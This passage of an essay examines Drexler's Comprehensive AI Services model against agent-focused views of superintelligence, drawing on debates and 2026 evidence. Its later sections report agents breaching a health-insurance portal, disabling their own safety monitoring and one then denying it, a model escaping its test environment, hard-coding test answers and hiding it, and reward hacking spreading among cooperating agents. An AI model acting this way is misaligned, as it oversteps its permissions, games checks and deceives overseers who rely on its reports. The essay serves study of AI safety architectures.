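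### AI as a collection of services

Gwern cited programs that design neural networks as evidence of the advantages of agents. Drexler, by then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, cited some of the same experiments in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) as early signs that AI could speed up AI research without any self-improving agent. He called his model Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. He had circulated the text in parts since December 2016.

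In this model, a service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. General intelligence is the ability to keep developing new services until they cover every task people want done. In the talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (EA Global, 2018), Drexler explained that "comprehensive" in CAIS has the same role as "general" in AGI. He wanted a different term because people who heard "AGI" thought of an agent.

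Drexler's main example of a service that could be both superintelligent and safe is translation. The system receives a text, produces a translation and stops. Knowing a great deal about psychology, history and chemistry might improve its translations, but would not give it plans for the future. Drexler argued that if developers reward both quality and efficiency, training will push the system to use its computation only for translation. He wrote that well-optimised components "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination". He acknowledged in part that this depends on the objective. Stronger optimisation reduces side effects when the task has limits and the objective penalises resource use and unintended effects, but an instruction to make as much money as possible sets no such limits.

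Drexler also kept development separate from application. The translator does not contain the machinery that built it, and its developers can test a fixed version before releasing it. This separation also has a commercial advantage. A developer that collects data from a thousand self-driving cars gathers driving experience a thousand times faster than a single car could, and it can send the improved software to every car, so a car that learned only from its own trips could not compete.

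AI can still improve AI very quickly under this arrangement. Drexler reasoned that if AI can eventually automate every human task, it can automate AI research too. One system might design training methods while others develop tests, search for network designs or plan new chips. Each advance makes the next one easier, and recursive improvement happens across the whole research process. This improvement has no obvious upper limit, yet no single system has to rewrite itself or be good at everything. His slides for a workshop in Puerto Rico, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), present this argument as a series of questions, starting with where AI systems come from and leading from research and development to CAIS.

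Agents are among the products of this process, but they do not drive it. Drexler accepted agents with stable, bounded tasks. A self-driving car in his model steers and brakes without asking its passengers, so it is an agent by Karnofsky's definition. Drexler considered it unnecessary to build a single system that keeps transforming itself while pursuing its own goals in the world. Gwern's reading list is therefore misleading when it describes the report as a case for narrow tool AI.

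### Whether a self-transforming agent would add anything

Drexler answered two reasons for expecting such agents. One was that self-improving AI would almost unavoidably produce them. He replied that any system able to improve itself must already be good at AI development, and that its makers could use this skill in their ordinary research. Putting the whole research process into one autonomous agent would make the engineering harder, since "drawing a conceptual boundary around a system does not simplify its contents".

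The other reason was that such agents would be irresistibly useful. Drexler replied that people value AI for what it does, such as designing a spacecraft or caring for a patient, and that a process that could develop any service on demand could provide all of this. Customers would gain nothing from having the developer and the product combined in one agent, and would lose the chance to test components separately, compare competing proposals and have independent systems look for faults.

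Part of this is true by definition, because if CAIS includes every useful service, an agent can't add another. Drexler wrote that anyone who thinks an AGI agent could offer services beyond CAIS has either misunderstood the model or rejected it as unworkable. An agent might still provide the same services sooner or more cheaply, if connecting many specialised systems took a lot of work. Drexler noted that critics had brought up the cost of development, and answered that engineers already build broad systems by combining narrower ones. A car with a conversational interface, for example, combines vision, planning and speech. This shows that combining systems is practical, but not that it will always be the cheapest approach.

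Drexler partly accepted Gwern's point about delay. In markets and on battlefields, the need for fast reactions can justify handing tactical control to AI. But strategic decisions have higher stakes and are less urgent, and people can evaluate an AI's advice before they choose, so he saw little incentive to hand those decisions over. Basic AI research could also run fast with little supervision, because it produces components that do not act on the world directly. His argument depends on strategic decisions remaining slower than tactical ones. If rivals' AI systems began to change the situation within hours, senior decision-makers would face some of the same pressure as traders to hand over control.

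Drexler presented the services model as both a description and a recommendation. He thought it already described how companies developed AI and could extend continuously to superintelligent systems. He also proposed guidelines for keeping to it, because developers would adopt safety measures more readily if these did not slow them down. The recommendation is necessary because somebody could still build an AGI even if the incentives to do so are weak. Many people dream of building one for its own sake, and Drexler considered it likely that somebody would do so "unless actively prevented".

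CAIS would make a dangerous agent easier to build, since services able to develop any AI system could also develop that agent. Drexler hoped that highly capable services would exist first and help people contain it. He also listed risks that don't require a rogue agent. Criminals and aggressive governments could use the services, legal uses could hurt businesses and jobs, and some products would harm people who enjoyed them, as addictive games already did.

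He was least certain about what happens when many services work together. He saw no clear boundary between agents and other systems, and warned that a combination of services might begin to behave like an agent even if nobody designed it to. He called for more study of the conditions that could cause this. People might also deliberately build adaptive agents with open-ended goals, such as making money, which he thought would present "particularly difficult problems".

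## The factory parallel and the rise of AI agents, 2019 to 2026

In January 2019, as Drexler's report came out, two readers compared it with his work on nanotechnology. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the services model with Drexler several times, noted "clear parallels" as background in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). Drexler had promoted atomically precise manufacturing in place of self-replicating nanomachines, and now he was promoting CAIS in place of a self-improving superintelligence. Eighteen days later, the blogger Peter McCluskey developed the comparison in *Drexler on AI Risk* (2019). He wrote that CAIS removes the "self-" from recursive self-improvement much as nanofactories removed it from self-replication. In both cases, he said, the replacement is a more decentralised process that keeps more features of existing factories or AI systems.

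McCluskey did not count the resemblance in Drexler's favour. He suspected that nanotechnology had shaped Drexler's views on AI, and that Yudkowsky's views followed a science-fiction pattern in which one man saves or destroys the world. He thought neither influence was much evidence of who was right.

Drexler mentions nanotechnology in both his 2018 talk on CAIS and *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his January 2026 summary of two years of essays, but he doesn't draw the parallel in either. In the talk, he brings it up mainly to observe that it had become hard to discuss just as advanced AI had become respectable. In the summary, he mentions recursive improvement and molecular manufacturing in the same footnote but doesn't compare them. The lesson he does take from nanotechnology is that a complex idea loses its qualifications as it spreads through public debate, until critics are rejecting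 a caricature such as the swarm of nanobots.

### Matching the two arguments

Ngo and McCluskey supply about half of the comparison. The rest follows from putting Drexler's statements on the two subjects side by side.

| Manufacturing | AI | Who makes the match |
|---|---|---|
| An assembler copies itself | An agent improves itself | Ngo and McCluskey |
| In a nanofactory, no single machine can copy itself | Many services have narrow goals and do not form a unified agent | McCluskey |
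| Nanofactories help to make better nanofactories | AI services help to develop better services | McCluskey |
| Autonomy costs money and adds nothing to the product | Customers gain nothing from an agent with goals of its own | McCluskey, with doubts about AI |
| Fabricators depend on outside power, materials and instructions | Services depend on a client for tasks and resources | Inference |
| Living cells inspired the self-copying design | Evolved minds inspired the idea of an AI with drives | Inference |
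| Deliberate misuse remains a leading danger | Deliberate misuse remains a leading danger | Inference |

The outside supply gives a factory's operator a way to stop its growth. Services have a comparable limit, since Drexler described them in the 2018 talk as working "in bounded time with bounded resources". In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler traces the fear of AI drives to biology, where the idea of the self-copying assembler also came from. Organisms that failed to preserve themselves left no descendants, so people expect any intelligence to want to survive. But developers select AI models for how well they perform tasks.

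In both fields Drexler came to worry more about people than about runaway machines. He told his 2018 audience that an AI's attempt to take over the world deserved some thought but was not the dominant concern. Such a plan, he argued, would have to include overthrowing the Chinese government on the first try, against unknown defences, and an intelligent system would not recommend anything so risky. He thought human leaders would understand strategy sooner than AI systems and would know better how to evade intelligence agencies. He feared a growth in capabilities that "can amplify many different purposes, including the purposes of bad actors".

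His point about China depends on rivals having comparable technology. A government with a large secret lead in computer chips would have less to fear from retaliation, whether the plan came from its ministers or from its AI.

### Autonomy as a cost and as a benefit

The parallel is weakest on incentives. McCluskey thought most nanotechnology developers would clearly prefer the factory, which was safer and had few downsides. He found the incentives less clear for AI, because it was harder to tell whether an agent would have advantages.

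McCluskey's test case was a cure for cancer. Drexler did not want anyone to give an AI that goal and leave it unsupervised, since it might misjudge what people would accept and propose, say, freezing the patients. Instead, people would divide the goal into narrower ones, with a lot of help from AI, and check each of them. McCluskey guessed that the checking would delay a cure by hours to months. He expected most people to accept this and could not think of a realistic case in which the delay would give someone a strong reason to use an agent, though he found the cancer example unsettlingly close to one. He was around 50% confident that CAIS and a normal degree of vigilance would be enough to prevent a global catastrophe. Much depended on relatively responsible organisations developing CAIS well before anyone else had equally powerful AI, which he considered one of the weakest parts of Drexler's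 analysis.

By 2026 it was easier to see the appeal of leaving an AI to work on its own. In *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026), Jack Clark described setting several research agents to work before a hike at dawn. When he got back into phone reception, he found reports on solar panel prices, the history of seat belts and other subjects. Clark, who works at the AI company Anthropic and summarises research papers as a hobby, had a good idea of how long such work takes by hand, and each report would have taken him perhaps a week. He was planning "lieutenant agents" that would assign more tasks while he slept.

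For Clark, much of the value of his agents was that they could work without him there. A nanofactory's customer gains nothing comparable from a fabricator that can move around on its own. The parallel therefore fails for autonomy, but it may still hold for open-ended goals, because each of Clark's agents had a definite question to answer and finished with a report. Drexler argues mainly against agents whose goals have no such end. Clark found much of *Framework for a Hypercapable World* sensible.

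### How little it takes to make an agent

Turning a nanofactory into grey goo would mean designing all the parts it lacks, but a short program like Tallinn's, which carries out all the model's suggestions, can be enough to turn a model into an agent. The blogger Scott Alexander changed his mind about Drexler's argument largely because of this difference.

Alexander had been sympathetic at first. In *Book Review* (2019), his review of *Reframing Superintelligence*, he compared services to the machines that replaced muscle. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body, but people built the car, the crane and the gun separately. The idea now seemed like common sense to him, and he was worried that he hadn't thought of it years earlier. He still had doubts. Planning a defence against nuclear attack, for example, offers few past cases to learn from and seems to need general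 reasoning. Drexler's answer was that such reasoning could still be a service, perhaps with a new kind of architecture, but Alexander wasn't sure. He also wondered whether agents might be easier to train than services if developers let AI systems teach themselves in simulated worlds. He reached no firm conclusion.

His second discussion, *Practically-a-book review* (2022), covered a debate between Yudkowsky and Ngo. Alexander wrote that Drexler's argument had convinced him when he first read it and that Yudkowsky had now "unconvinced" him. Ngo had imagined an AI that writes plans for hypothetical situations and never carries them out. Yudkowsky replied that the same planner would be dangerous, with no internal change, if someone described the real world to it as another hypothetical.

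Alexander added a thought experiment about a perfect text predictor. To continue a story about a malevolent superintelligence, it would have to work out exactly what such an agent would do, so it would need an accurate model of one. It would then lack only a connection between that model and its own output. He feared that training might create the connection by accident if behaving like an agent earned more reward, but he could not tell whether the chance was 50% or 99%.

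The thought experiment is a good argument that a sufficiently capable planner is close to being an agent. It is less informative about present systems, because it assumes a machine that predicts perfectly. In a later post, reproduced on the index page *Eric Drexler*, Alexander still listed Drexler's 2019 report among the works of AI futurism that have aged best. He could consistently believe both that useful services would arrive first, as Drexler predicted, and that they would not stay safe.

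### Strong services and weak services

Ngo summed up his own objection as a dilemma: a powerful service is hard to make safe, and weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He gave the example of writing his essay, which required him to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, formed from conversations and reading, that kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how to divide that work between one service that understands an idea and another that writes about it. Systems that learned a whole task at once were already beating those whose internal parts people had designed.

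Some service would also have to direct the others. Ngo thought this overseer would need broad knowledge of the world and the ability to follow long plans, making it much like the agent that CAIS was meant to avoid. People might then lose their part in the process. A company whose chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's strategy has little reason to keep the executive, and might give the combined system a goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

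Nanofactory designers do not face the same dilemma, because they know what each part does, and small blocks join into larger ones by the same simple step at every level. Nobody has an equally simple way to join small pieces of thought into a large one.

Nate Soares, who heads the institute that Karnofsky had assessed in 2012, raised a similar objection with Drexler. He expected either that the separate services would lack something central to intelligence or that one of them would contain a full AGI. Drexler replied that his safety argument relies on how hard it is for systems to collude when their designers have deliberately made them different, and that it sets no limit on how intelligent those systems may be. He added that systems with focused abilities could already do valuable defensive work by designing protective technology and testing it against simulated attacks.

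Events have supported Ngo's view on generality. Leading companies now train one very large model on a wide range of material and adapt it to thousands of uses, because training a new system for every task would waste much computing power. *Reframing Superintelligence*, which came out shortly before this became the usual method, did not discuss it. A flaw in the shared model can appear in every product built on it, so the services are less independent than they look.

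Phoenix had made a comparable change when he replaced single-purpose mills with general-purpose fabricators, which the rest of the factory then had to restrain. Drexler takes a similar approach to AI in *Orchestrating Intelligence* (June 2025), which describes general models directing specialised agents and treats being a generalist as one more specialised role.

### A warning sign and the evidence of 2026

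McCluskey suggested that experts would have a clear sign that the risks were high and something was wrong with the CAIS model if developers had to give their systems broad goals to compete. A program with a narrow goal waits for a command, produces a result and returns to its earlier state, whereas an agent with a broad goal might try to maximise a company's share price. McCluskey admitted that the two are harder to tell apart once a program can remember things, but he expected specialists to agree on the cases that matter.

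A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. This was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, the evaluation organisation METR (November 2026) reported that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, and put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. These figures show a steep rise in how much work a model can do unattended, but not a move to broad goals, since the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers. Longer tasks do, however, include more decisions that nobody reviews as they happen.

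Google DeepMind's figures also concern autonomy, here in AI research. Decrypt (October 2026), in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, reported that AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. It also reported that the laboratory had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress. According to The News International (November 2026), in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains. Despite the term, he meant AI helping to build its successors, which is the kind of improvement Drexler described. The two accounts differ on how much AI has helped, but neither describes a single agent rewriting itself.

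OpenAI's published incidents are more troubling for the services model. Fortune counted 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June (*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...*, October 2026). In one June case, an agent broke into a data portal of Australia's public health insurance scheme (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, November 2026). In two others, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, ABC News, October 2026). One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

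These cases are also about autonomy, and 19 of them do not give a rate. McCluskey's warning sign tracks the goals that developers choose, so it would have missed the problem in the monitoring cases, where the instructions were routine. A system can pursue a narrow goal by means that nobody wanted. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* holds that bounded tasks do not give rise to drives such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown. That may be true, but an agent can disable a monitor it sees as an obstacle without having a lasting drive.

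In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Sumer Vaid tested something closer to Drexler's idea of safety through many components. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments on six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the cheat did little to prevent cheating, which also carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

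Suppose that one agent does a job, another checks it, and each cheats 2% of the time. If they act independently, both cheat on one job in 2,500. If the checker cheats 44% of the time when the first agent does, both cheat on about one job in 114, which is 22 times as often. Besides using multiple systems, Drexler's architectures give them opposing roles, train them differently and restrict what they can communicate. Vaid's results make the limits on communication look essential, because agents that can watch one another may stop being independent checks even if they never conspire.

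### Two readings of the agent boom

Drexler sees the spread of agents as largely confirming his model. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* he writes that "agentic" workflows mostly organise work on particular tasks and do not involve a system pursuing its own agenda. He compares them to the institutions that sent spacecraft to the Moon, in which no single person understood everything. Competing models would propose plans, people would choose among the plans with AI advice, specialised systems would carry out limited parts of the work, and others would check the results. He still sees no need for a breakthrough in self-improvement, and asks "where is the self?" He produced the essay in roughly this way, having Anthropic's model Claude summarise the core of his earlier articles, then directing the revisions and editing the text.

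Yudkowsky and Soares see the same products as tools turning into agents. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, they argue that developers grow AI systems through training and cannot make them docile just by wishing, and that training on harder problems tends to produce more driven systems. Their examples include OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers without solving the problem. Users reported that it also hid having done so. Developers also have a commercial reason to build agents, since customers want them and investors are excited about them. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year.

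Drexler is more accurate about what most customers ask for, which is a finished piece of work. Yudkowsky and Soares better explain how a system can depart from its instructions, and the OpenAI incidents since then fit their explanation well. Drexler accepts that cheating and deception by AI are real risks, but he treats them as engineering and governance problems that follow from particular choices, not as inevitable results of intelligence.

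Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues saw the commercial trend toward agents as a reason to build tool AI deliberately. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use them to answer questions, with explicit estimates of uncertainty. Researchers could use it to speed up their work. It could also estimate how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm, so that other software could block the action if the risk was too high. Drexler had sketched a similar safeguard in 2018, in which a planning system, before acting, could consult a model that predicts what people would think of the action.

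Phoenix and Drexler could count on a manufacturer's self-interest, because the safe factory was also cheaper to build. Bengio and his colleagues argue from precaution, while the leading companies are investing in agents. Governments or other funders may therefore have to pay for a Scientist AI or require it. Its developers will have to control which programs can query it, because a system that predicts the results of actions well enough to block harmful ones could also help an agent choose them.
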